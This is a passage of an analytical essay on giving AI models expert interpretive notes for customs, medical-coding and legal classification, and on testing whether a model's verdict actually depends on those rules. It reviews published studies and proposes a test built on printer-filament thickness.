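The simplest method is to put every note in the prompt, so that no search can miss one. This is feasible for the official guidelines to ICD-10-CM, the American system of diagnosis codes, which are 115 pages long (Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues, 2025, *Code Like Humans*). It is harder for the tariff, whose notes run to as many as a few thousand pages, according to Zhang and colleagues. The model still has to find the relevant passage, and any outdated note is included in every case. General advice can also affect cases it does not fit. For example, the warning about exception chains led Claude Opus 4.6 to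 approve unqualified spacecraft pilots.

Search software can instead select the notes whose meaning is closest to the case. But similarity does not reliably show whether a note is still valid. De Martim gives the example of someone asking whether Brazil's constitution protected a right to housing in 1999. It did not, because an amendment added that right in 2000, but the old and new versions share most of their words.

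An interpretation can also go out of date while the text stays the same. Brazil's constitutional wording on the presumption of innocence has not changed since 1988. A 1991 ruling allowed imprisonment after a conviction at second instance. A 2009 ruling required a final judgment first, a 2016 ruling reversed that, and in 2019 the courts returned to the 2009 position. A commentary from 2017 would quote the current text correctly but give a rule that no longer applies.

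The same thing happens in customs. Yang and colleagues point out that the US database of customs rulings contains many revoked ones. In one of their cases, an agent cited two rulings on disposable gloves and returned a code that the tariff no longer contains.

Search results may also be given to a model without their legal rank. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' study classified decorative PVC stickers as printed pictures and cited four rulings on similar goods. Under a binding section note in the tariff, plastics whose printing is more than incidental belong in the chapter on printed matter, except for goods of headings 39.18 and 39.19. Self-adhesive stickers may well fall under that exception, but the agent's explanation does not mention the note.

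A system can also load notes only when they bear on a candidate answer, as the customs workflow does. Motzfeldt and colleagues do this for diagnosis codes. One model call finds candidate codes, and another receives those codes with the patient's record and the guidelines for their chapters, which average about three pages each. This keeps each note with its provision, as long as someone updates the links when the rules change.

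If a system supplies notes only with candidate provisions, the model does not receive a note whose provision is not a candidate. This weakness matters most when the note is meant to add a candidate. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) describes a hospital admission that needed 17 diagnosis codes, where short instructions in the manual could direct the coder to look up another code before the answer was complete.

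Experts can also turn notes into explicit rules about which provision prevails. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to EU rules on how police handle personal data. Some of the exception rules appear nowhere in the legislation, so the people encoding the law have to supply them. If two rules give contradictory answers, the system records the conflict for an expert, who can correct the rules. The researchers expect most contradictions to come from encoding errors or missing exceptions, not from the law itself.

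With this method, a model can't overlook the note. But a cautious phrase such as "may be a finished article" has to become a definite condition, and an exception based on an old ruling stays in force until somebody edits it. A wrong exception can also remove the contradiction that would have alerted the expert.

### Decision rules that did not help

Yang and colleagues tested expert guidance directly by adding six "decision rules" to the prompts of three agents, all of which used GPT-5. These are the percentages of correct ten-digit codes:

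| Agent | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| SmolAgents, with photographs | 46.83 | 43.83 |
| Aworld | 41.30 | 42.95 |
| WebSailor | 35.44 | 35.43 |

Yang's team conclude that agents struggle to apply rules written by people. The experiment can't establish this, because the rules themselves were faulty. They are a loose paraphrase of the General Interpretive Rules and depart from the official wording in several places:

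- The paraphrase of Rule 2(b) classifies a plastic cup with a metal base by its original material, plastic. The official rule refers goods made of more than one material to Rule 3, as *Intelligent Automation for FDI Facilitation* (2025) correctly summarises it.
- The paraphrase of Rule 3(a) leaves out the exception for headings that each cover only part of a set. Its example prefers "domestic electro-mechanical appliance" to "toothbrush" for an electric toothbrush, on the ground that the first is more specific.
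- The paraphrase of Rule 5(b) puts reusable packing under its own heading. The official rule is merely not binding for such packing.

An agent that followed these instructions faithfully could therefore get some products wrong.

The rules may also have added little. The official versions are public, so GPT-5 had probably seen them in training, and the agents could search the web for them. None of the six rules explains individual headings, which the agents most needed help with.

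The longer prompt could also have changed how the agents worked. WebSailor did worse the more it reasoned before searching, and instructions to apply six rules in order might have led SmolAgents to reason more before searching.

Yang and colleagues report this comparison only for complete ten-digit codes, so we don't know whether the rules helped with headings and subheadings. Many of the benchmark's labels are also disputed, but this explains less than it seems to, because the experts used the same decision rules to label products for which they found no similar ruling. An agent that applied the rules as the experts did should have moved closer to the labels.

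Chance could also explain SmolAgents' drop, which amounts to 19 of the 632 products. The paper gives no margin of error. Two of the scores, 42.95% and 35.43%, are not possible for a single run on all 632 products. Some products may be missing from those runs, or the figures may be averages.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving the same agent the official wording, the paraphrase and an unrelated text of equal length, then comparing the six-digit codes it assigns with each. Testing notes on individual headings would need another experiment.

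### Tests with medical-coding guidelines

Medical coding offers better evidence because coders have to follow official guidelines. Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, gave models nine tools for searching the official index, checking codes and reading the guidelines. They compared the results with those of the same models working from memory.

With the tools, Claude Opus 4.6's F1 score on rare codes rose from 0.182 to 0.354. A separate test covered records that included injuries or their external causes, where the guidelines require several codes that fit together. For example, someone who breaks a wrist falling from a ladder in the garden may need codes for the fracture, the fall and the place. On the common codes in this test, Opus's score rose from 0.050 to 0.280. The tools supplied the index and the code lists as well as the guidelines,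 so the gains can't be attributed to the guidelines alone.

The team also removed just the prompt's instruction to add external-cause codes, which comes closer to testing a single note. On common codes, Opus scored 0.318 with the instruction and 0.316 without it, while GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.322 to 0.091. The margins of error are wide, but the result suggests that one model can need a note that another does not. A developer who changes models would therefore have to test the notes again.

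Motzfeldt and colleagues found that adding chapter guidelines improved a model's choice among candidate codes, especially when there were many candidates, but in that test they had put every correct code on the list. When Yock and colleagues ran the complete workflow with Opus 4.6, it had the best score of any system on rare codes in general (0.560) but scored only 0.010 to 0.027 on the injury and external-cause codes. They attribute the low scores to the workflow's fixed search, which could not find the companion codes.

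Their own agent had a milder form of the problem. Depending on the type of code, 66–86% of the injury and external-cause codes it missed had never appeared in its searches. The requirement to add a place code comes from the guidelines, so a patient's record seldom prompts a search for one. The model therefore needs the instruction to add such codes before it searches.

Past decisions may be more useful than notes for frequent cases. In the injury test, a much smaller model trained on past records from the same hospital scored 0.435 on the common codes without reading any guidelines. However, a model trained on such records also learns the hospital's coding errors.

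### Statutes in a bar exam

A model given the right text may still apply it badly. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) had three models answer 21 essay questions. The models were o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all from April 2025 or earlier. They received the question alone, the question with sample answers from other years, or the question with both those sample answers and the relevant statutes. Law lecturers marked the 189 answers and commented on 104 of them.

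When the model had only sample answers, 11 of the 32 answers that received comments (34.3% in the paper) were criticized for missing or incorrect statutes. When it also had the statutes, 6 of 36 were (16.7%). The share criticized for applying the law weakly to the facts hardly changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36.

These numbers are small and the comments were optional, so the drop in statute errors could be chance. But a separate check of all 189 answers supports it. When the models had the statutes, the share of their references to laws and precedents that were false fell from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3 and from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus.

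Claude 3 Opus's average mark rose from 30.4 to 37.1 out of 100, and the other two models gained about one mark. The gains were no larger even though one of the researchers had selected the statutes by consulting published answers, which gave the models a strong hint about the issues in each question. An ordinary search would not have those answers to guide it.

### Agreement between model judges

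Some notes explain how to interpret rules in general, as judges' traditional canons do. One such canon is to read words in their ordinary meaning. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether such canons make models agree more often. Five open models read real chatbot conversations and judged whether each reply complied with a rule from the 2023 constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

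Without guidance, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases for 20 of the 56 rules. The team tested twelve interpretive instructions on the five rules with the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. One instruction was to read the rule narrowly, another was to read it broadly, and the other ten were adapted from more specific canons.

The judges disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction. Many canons reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring solely humanity's benefit.

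The team also tried rewriting rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and software kept those that produced the least disagreement. This time the "judges" were one model given the twelve different instructions. The table shows the average entropy for the five rules they rewrote, with the rules shortened. Entropy is 0 when all twelve judges agree and about 0.41 when one disagrees.

| Original: a response must | Revised: a response must | Before | After |
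|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and other rights | not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and expression | not violate it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

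Most of the seven people who reviewed these revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but the first revision replaces a duty to oppose torture with a ban on promoting it. A literal judge might fail a pancake recipe under the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, while every judge can pass it under the new one. A neutral account of medieval torture would also pass under the new rule, although the original arguably required some condemnation. The paper's discussion of this change swaps the two versions.

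Agreement between judges, like agreement between encodings, is therefore weak evidence of correctness. Judges who read a rule narrowly can agree with each other but reach the opposite answer from judges who read it broadly, and some of the conversations produced opposite answers. He et al. acknowledge that their rewriting procedure does not guarantee the meaning the rulemaker intended.

Experts can rewrite their own notes this way, though not a statute. If the note on heading 39.19 put all self-adhesive plastic film there, models would probably agree with each other more often, but in HMRC's view they would be wrong about the phone protector. A revised note therefore needs testing against an independent answer key as well as for consistency.

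### Commentaries written by models

Since expert notes are expensive to write and maintain, researchers have tried generating them automatically. German lawyers rely on commentaries, which collect the arguments about the meaning of each provision of a statute. A judge might consult one on whether the shock of witnessing an accident counts as an injury to "health" under the Civil Code.

In *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation*, Prior, Wais and Grabmair (2025) used 4,555 decisions of Germany's Federal Court of Justice to produce commentaries on four provisions of the Code. A model summarised the relevant paragraphs and gave them keywords, software grouped similar paragraphs, and a model wrote a section on each group. The system can update a commentary within minutes of a new decision.

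A team member with legal training scored the texts without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4.5's texts scored highest, averaging 4.4 out of 5. However, none of the four models averaged more than 3.75 on whether each citation supported the statement before it. The texts also failed to weigh competing opinions on difficult points, although Prior and colleagues say people often consult a commentary for this purpose. A model that relied on one of these texts could treat a disputed reading as settled.

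The grouping step could remove from the commentary an exception that courts have applied only a few times, because a group needs at least 20 entries and the software discards any entry that does not fit into one. Half of the Code's provisions appear in three or fewer of the decisions, so the method would have little material for most of them. The team scored the commentaries as texts but did not test whether a model decides cases better with them.

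## Testing which rules a decision depended on

A model given a tariff note may classify a product correctly without using the note. It may reproduce the code from its training data or infer it from the product's name. Citing the note doesn't show that the model used it, because the model can choose the code first and find a matching rule afterwards. Unlike a rule engine, a model doesn't produce a log of the rules that led to its decision.

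Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) drew part of this distinction in *Hallucination-Free?*, which tested three commercial AI tools for legal research in 2024 with 202 questions. They judged whether an answer was correct (true and relevant) separately from whether it was grounded (citing legal documents that support its main points). For example, "yes" is a correct answer to whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which concerns police questioning of suspects, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. The team counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, and found them in 17% to 33% of the tools' answers.

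An answer can be correct and grounded even if the cited rule had no influence on it. Suppose a model classifies a plastic filament 1.75 mm thick under heading 39.16 and cites that heading, which covers plastic monofilament thicker than 1 mm. The code is right and the heading supports it. But if the model would give the same answer with the limit in the prompt changed to 2 mm, it did not get its answer from that limit. A lawyer can check correctness and groundedness by comparing the answer with the law, but checking whether the answer depended on the rule requires changing the rule and running the case again.

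### Deleting, swapping and negating the rule

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, did this with 3,946 cases from 20 areas, including data protection, money laundering and the content policies of online platforms. Each prompt gave a rule and a description of what someone had done, and asked for a verdict of "compliant" or "non-compliant". The team then kept the description and altered the rule in three ways:

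- **Deletion:** they left the space for the rule empty.
- **Swap:** they inserted a rule from another area, so that a data-protection case might come with a rule about cryptocurrency.
- **Negation:** they changed "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not", and skipped rules that contained neither word.

For each case and alteration, the sensitivity score is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it stays the same. A model's score is the average, which is the share of verdicts that changed. The results were:

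| Model | Deleted | Swapped | Negated | Overall | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 7.0% | 91.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 8.1% | 90.9% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 90.3% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 9.4% | 90.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 51.1% | 50.0% |

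On average, only about 7% of verdicts changed, largely because the descriptions must often have given away the answer. The last column shows that the four general-purpose models were right in roughly nine out of ten cases when the prompt contained no rule. For example, a model hardly needs a health-privacy rule to judge that a clinic should not have sold its patients' records.

Llama Guard was trained to check messages against fourteen fixed categories of unsafe content, and Sadhu's team replaced those categories with the regulatory rule. Llama Guard then classified almost everything as compliant and was correct about half the time. This result is a reason not to use a safety filter for a task it wasn't trained for, but it is weak evidence of how such filters perform on their own categories.

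A model that nearly always gives the same answer can't change its verdict often, whatever happens to the rule. The team therefore calculated how often each model's verdict would change if its answers before and after the alteration had nothing to do with each other. Let p be the share of cases that the model calls compliant with the original rule, and q the share with the altered rule. A verdict can change from compliant to non-compliant, with probability p(1 − q), or the other way, with probability q(1 − p). The chance rate is the sum:

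p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

For Llama Guard, p was 0.985 and q was 0.996:

0.985 × 0.004 + 0.996 × 0.015 = 0.0039 + 0.0149 ≈ 0.019

Chance alone would change 1.9% of its verdicts, and 1.3% did change. The general-purpose models classified about half of the cases as compliant, so their chance rates are 48% to 50%, far above their actual scores of 7% to 9%.

Changing verdicts less often than chance is weaker evidence that a model ignores the rule than it may seem. The formula treats the two answers as unrelated, but both concern the same description, so any model that reads the description will change its verdict less often than chance. A better comparison would be the number of verdicts that should change, which the team did not work out. Some should stay the same: a company that handled personal data lawfully probably hasn't broken a rule about cryptocurrency either, so "compliant" can be right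 before and after a swap. When the rule is missing, neither of the two permitted answers is right.

### Cases that need the rule

Sadhu and colleagues then looked only at rule-necessary cases, which a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 of these, less than 5% of the total. Swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of the general-purpose models' verdicts on these cases, and all 49 of Llama Guard's.

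The evidence is thin for the team's conclusion that models follow the rule closely when they need it. The team selected cases where deleting the rule had changed the verdict, so these verdicts were easy to change, and the chance rate for a swap was 67% to 72%. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded it, at 78% against 67%. For Llama Guard, the chance rate was 100%. It rarely answered "non-compliant", so its rule-necessary cases were probably just those rare answers, and any other rule returned it to "compliant".

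The negation results, by contrast, suggest that the general-purpose models did not follow the rule closely. If they had, reversing the obligation should have changed their verdicts often. It changed only 33% to 52% of verdicts on rule-necessary cases, slightly below chance for all four models. The samples are small, though, with 31 to 53 cases per model.

Only six cases were rule-necessary for all four general-purpose models. A developer who changes models therefore has to identify these cases again.

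The researchers also measured the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. They found a direction in these numbers that separated compliant from non-compliant cases. Altering the rule shifted a case along this direction by 13% to 23% of the usual distance. The shift was small, but the models could have represented the rule elsewhere.

Two attempted remedies failed. The first required the model to quote the most relevant clause before giving its verdict. No model became significantly more accurate, and Qwen2.5's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points on the cases where the rule had seemed to matter least. The second adjusted the activations of the two Llama models towards "compliant" or "non-compliant". This did not significantly improve accuracy either, and there was little reason to expect it to, since pushing a model towards one answer does not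 make it use the rule.

The team may also have judged both remedies by the wrong measure. They reported whether accuracy rose on cases where Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B were already more than 92% accurate. The original problem was that verdicts were not sensitive enough to the rule, but the team did not report whether quoting the clause made them more sensitive.

The prompt may have lowered the scores because it included only the first 300 characters of each rule, or about 50 words. If the decisive clause came later, the model did not receive it and could not have applied it. The prompt that asked for a quotation included the full rule, so that experiment changed both the instruction and the amount of rule text.

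All five models are downloadable and date from 2024, and four have at most eight billion parameters. The results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026. The results also vary with the cases tested. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B contract excerpts and statements to check against them, altering the statement changed 32% of its answers, four times as many as in the main test. A bank that wants to know whether its system uses anti-money-laundering rules would therefore have to run the test on its own cases.

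### Changes with a known right answer

A test that changes a model's input is more informative if we know what the right answer should be after the change. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) studied models that check chatbot conversations against a list of rules supplied by the operator. The researchers took conversations that broke a rule and removed only that rule from the list. The conversation should then pass, because the remaining rules all permit it.

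Qwen3-4B gave the correct "safe" verdict in 64% of these cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specifically to apply such lists, was correct in only 36%. It seems to have learned what usually counts as a violation and kept flagging it after the operator had dropped the rule. The 64% is harder to interpret because the paper does not make clear whether it includes conversations that Qwen3-4B had called safe from the start. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B probably missed many violations, since its F1 score with the full list was only 0.27.

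Political scientists had developed similar tests two years earlier. They use codebooks, which define categories such as "riot" and "demonstration", so that different people sort news reports in the same way. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) proposed seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. The most useful for legal rules adds an odd exception to a category, stating that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. The tester can also add a sentence in support of elephants to the document. This gives four combinations, and the category should stop applying only when both the exception and the elephant are present. A model fails if it drops the category because of either one alone. The two small models that Halterman and Keith tested did poorly.

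Other changes, such as reordering the rules, should have no effect. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four small models classify political events. Adding expert guidance to the category names, in the form of examples and rules for difficult cases, raised the average F1 score from 0.457 to 0.633. But reversing the order of the entries in the improved codebook changed 21.2% of the answers. Accuracy barely moved, from 61.9% to 62.5%, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the effect. When Li and colleagues shuffled the operator's rules, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%.

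In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put definitions under different category names, so that the definition of a rally might appear under "march". On reports of US protests, Mistral 7B followed the new definitions in 10.75% of cases and kept to the original categories in 55.8%. This is a hard test because the model has to use ordinary words in the wrong sense, which it would not have to do if a tariff threshold were changed.

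Two of their other findings are more relevant to legal work. Training the models on past human decisions made them more accurate under the original codebook, but also more likely to keep using the old categories when the definitions changed. And when the prompt contained both new definitions and old examples, the models often followed the examples. After the team swapped the definitions of "protest" and "rally", a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.279 against the new definitions. Relabelling the examples to match raised this to 0.597. A customs office that revises a note should therefore also check the past rulings it supplies with it, or the model may continue to apply the old reading.

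### Rule relations and citations

A tester can also ask a model directly how the rules fit together. *RuleSafe-VL*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), does this for content moderation, with 2,166 combinations of images and text. The model has to identify which rules a post triggers and how they relate. For example, if a platform bans depictions of sexual violence but allows them when they raise awareness, the exception overrides the ban. The model also has to determine whether it has enough information to decide and, if not, what the outcome would be for different audiences and purposes.

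| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules that apply | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge whether the information is sufficient | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Get every outcome for a post right | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first three rows give macro-F1 and the last gives the percentage of posts. The ten models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, all from early 2026. LLaVAGuard, a model trained for safety work, recognised prohibited content very well but scored only 4.7 on identifying how rules relate. Giving the models the rules and relations explicitly did not reliably help them judge whether they had enough information. One model gained 5.5 points, but GPT-5.4 lost 3.8.

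These scores can help locate a weakness, but they don't show which rules a particular decision depended on. A model might correctly report that an exception overrides a ban and then decide the case without applying the exception.

More accurate citations still don't show which rules an answer depended on. In *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering*, Ju and Lee (2026) had models answer 231 questions about Korean research funding. Their output format requires the model to list each claim under the number of the rule it comes from, instead of adding citations at the end. With this format, 68.0% of the provisions that Qwen3.6-35B cited were in the answer key, compared with 57.0% without it, but the model left out slightly more of the provisions it should have cited.

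Putting each claim under a rule number makes an answer easier to check, but a model can still write a claim from memory and add a plausible number. A tester can use the number to choose which rule to remove next. If the claim stays the same without the rule, it probably did not depend on that rule.

### A test for a note on printer filament

These ideas can be combined to test an interpretive note. The printer filament that Zhang and colleagues use as an example suits this test because its classification depends on a number, its thickness. The filament is made of polylactic acid and is 1.75 mm thick.

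The official text of the Harmonized System leads to the answer in three steps:

1. Heading 39.07 includes polylactic acid, but only in "primary forms". A note to the chapter limits these to liquids, pastes, powders, granules and similar bulk forms, so a filament does not qualify.
2. Heading 39.16 covers plastic monofilament "of which any cross-sectional dimension exceeds 1 mm". The filament is 1.75 mm thick, so it fits.
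3. Heading 54.04, in the section on textiles, covers synthetic monofilament that is no thicker than 1 mm and weighs at least 67 grams per 10,000 metres. The filament is heavy enough, at roughly 30 kilograms, but too thick. A note to the section also excludes plastic monofilament thicker than 1 mm.

The right heading is therefore 39.16. If the limit were 2 mm throughout, the filament would be too thin for 39.16 and would belong in 54.04.

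Suppose an expert has written this note: "Classify printer filament by its form, not its material. If it is thicker than 1 mm, use 39.16. Otherwise use 54.04." A model that also receives the official headings could ignore the note and still find the limit. To test the note, we can blank out the limit wherever it appears in the legal text and leave it only in the note. The prompt should tell the model to work from the supplied documents, even if they differ from the tariff it remembers, and should allow the answer "undecided". We then run the same filament through four versions:

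| Version | Limit in the legal text | Limit in the note | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real limit | blank | 1 mm | 39.16 |
| No limit | blank | blank | undecided |
| Changed limit | blank | 2 mm | 54.04 |
| Conflict | 1 mm | 2 mm | 39.16 |

In the conflict version, the legal text is complete and the expert's note contradicts it. The correct heading is still 39.16, because headings, unlike the note, are law. This version tests whether the model follows the order of precedence between the two documents, while the others test whether it uses the note at all.

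Deleting the whole phrase about thickness from the section note, instead of blanking out the number, would make the note exclude *all* plastic monofilament from textiles. The answer would still be 39.16, so a model that ignored the edit would appear to have followed it. Changing the limit to 2 mm in heading 39.16 but not in 54.04 would leave a 1.75 mm filament covered by neither heading.

For a single filament, the answers to the first three versions could form these patterns:

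| Real limit | No limit | Changed limit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.16 | undecided | 54.04 | The model used the limit in the note. |
| 39.16 | 39.16 | 54.04 | It used the limit when it had one, and otherwise relied on memory or a guess. |
| 39.16 | 39.16 | 39.16 | The limit in the note made no difference. |
| 39.07 | 39.07 | 39.07 | It classified by material and never reached the limit. |
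| 54.04 | undecided | 39.16 | It read the limit but made the comparison the wrong way round. |

An ordinary accuracy test uses only the real limit, so the first three patterns would all get full marks. The last pattern would get full marks on a sensitivity score that counted only whether the answer changed when the limit did, although both answers are wrong. We need to record which answer the model gave as well as whether it changed.

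Testing one filament is not enough, because a model can change its answer by chance. A larger set could include 60 products between 1 and 2 mm thick and 40 outside that range, and only the headings of the first 60 should change with the limit. A filament of 2.85 mm, another common size, belongs in 39.16 under either limit, and one of 0.8 mm belongs in 54.04. Running each unchanged prompt twice would show how much the answers vary by chance.

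Imagine that a model gives these results for the 60 products:

- With the real limit, it classifies 57 correctly.
- Without a limit, it still answers 39.16 for 50 of those 57 and "undecided" for the other seven.
- With the changed limit, it moves 42 of the 57 to 54.04 and leaves 15 in 39.16.
- It puts the remaining three products in 39.07 every time.

The rule sensitivity to the changed limit is 42 out of 60, or 70%, and all of the changes are correct. Only seven cases are rule-necessary, because the model seems able to apply the real limit without the note in the rest. The 42 correct changes suggest that the model would usually follow the note if the limit changed, which is when an office would need it most, so the note is more useful than accuracy alone might suggest. The 15 products that stayed in 39.16 are worth investigating, since the model would probably misclassify similar goods after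 a real amendment.

The 40 other products are a check. If two of them also changed heading, and about as many did when we repeated the same prompt, the 42 changes would be mostly due to the limit. If 25 of the 40 changed, the model would be reacting to the edit without comparing each product's thickness with the limit.

The conflict version should be counted separately, because a model that does whatever the note says could score well on the other versions and badly on this one. All 60 products should be in 39.16, so each one the model moves to 54.04 is a case where it followed advice over the law. Stating the note's legal force more clearly might fix this, as might having software compare the note's numbers with the official text before the model sees either.

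The right answers are easy to derive from thickness. The note on self-adhesive film would be harder to test because it depends on whether a piece of plastic has become a finished article. An expert would have to write the expected answer for each altered version before seeing the model's answers, and a second expert should do the same independently. If the experts disagree on a case, it can't show whether the model followed the note.
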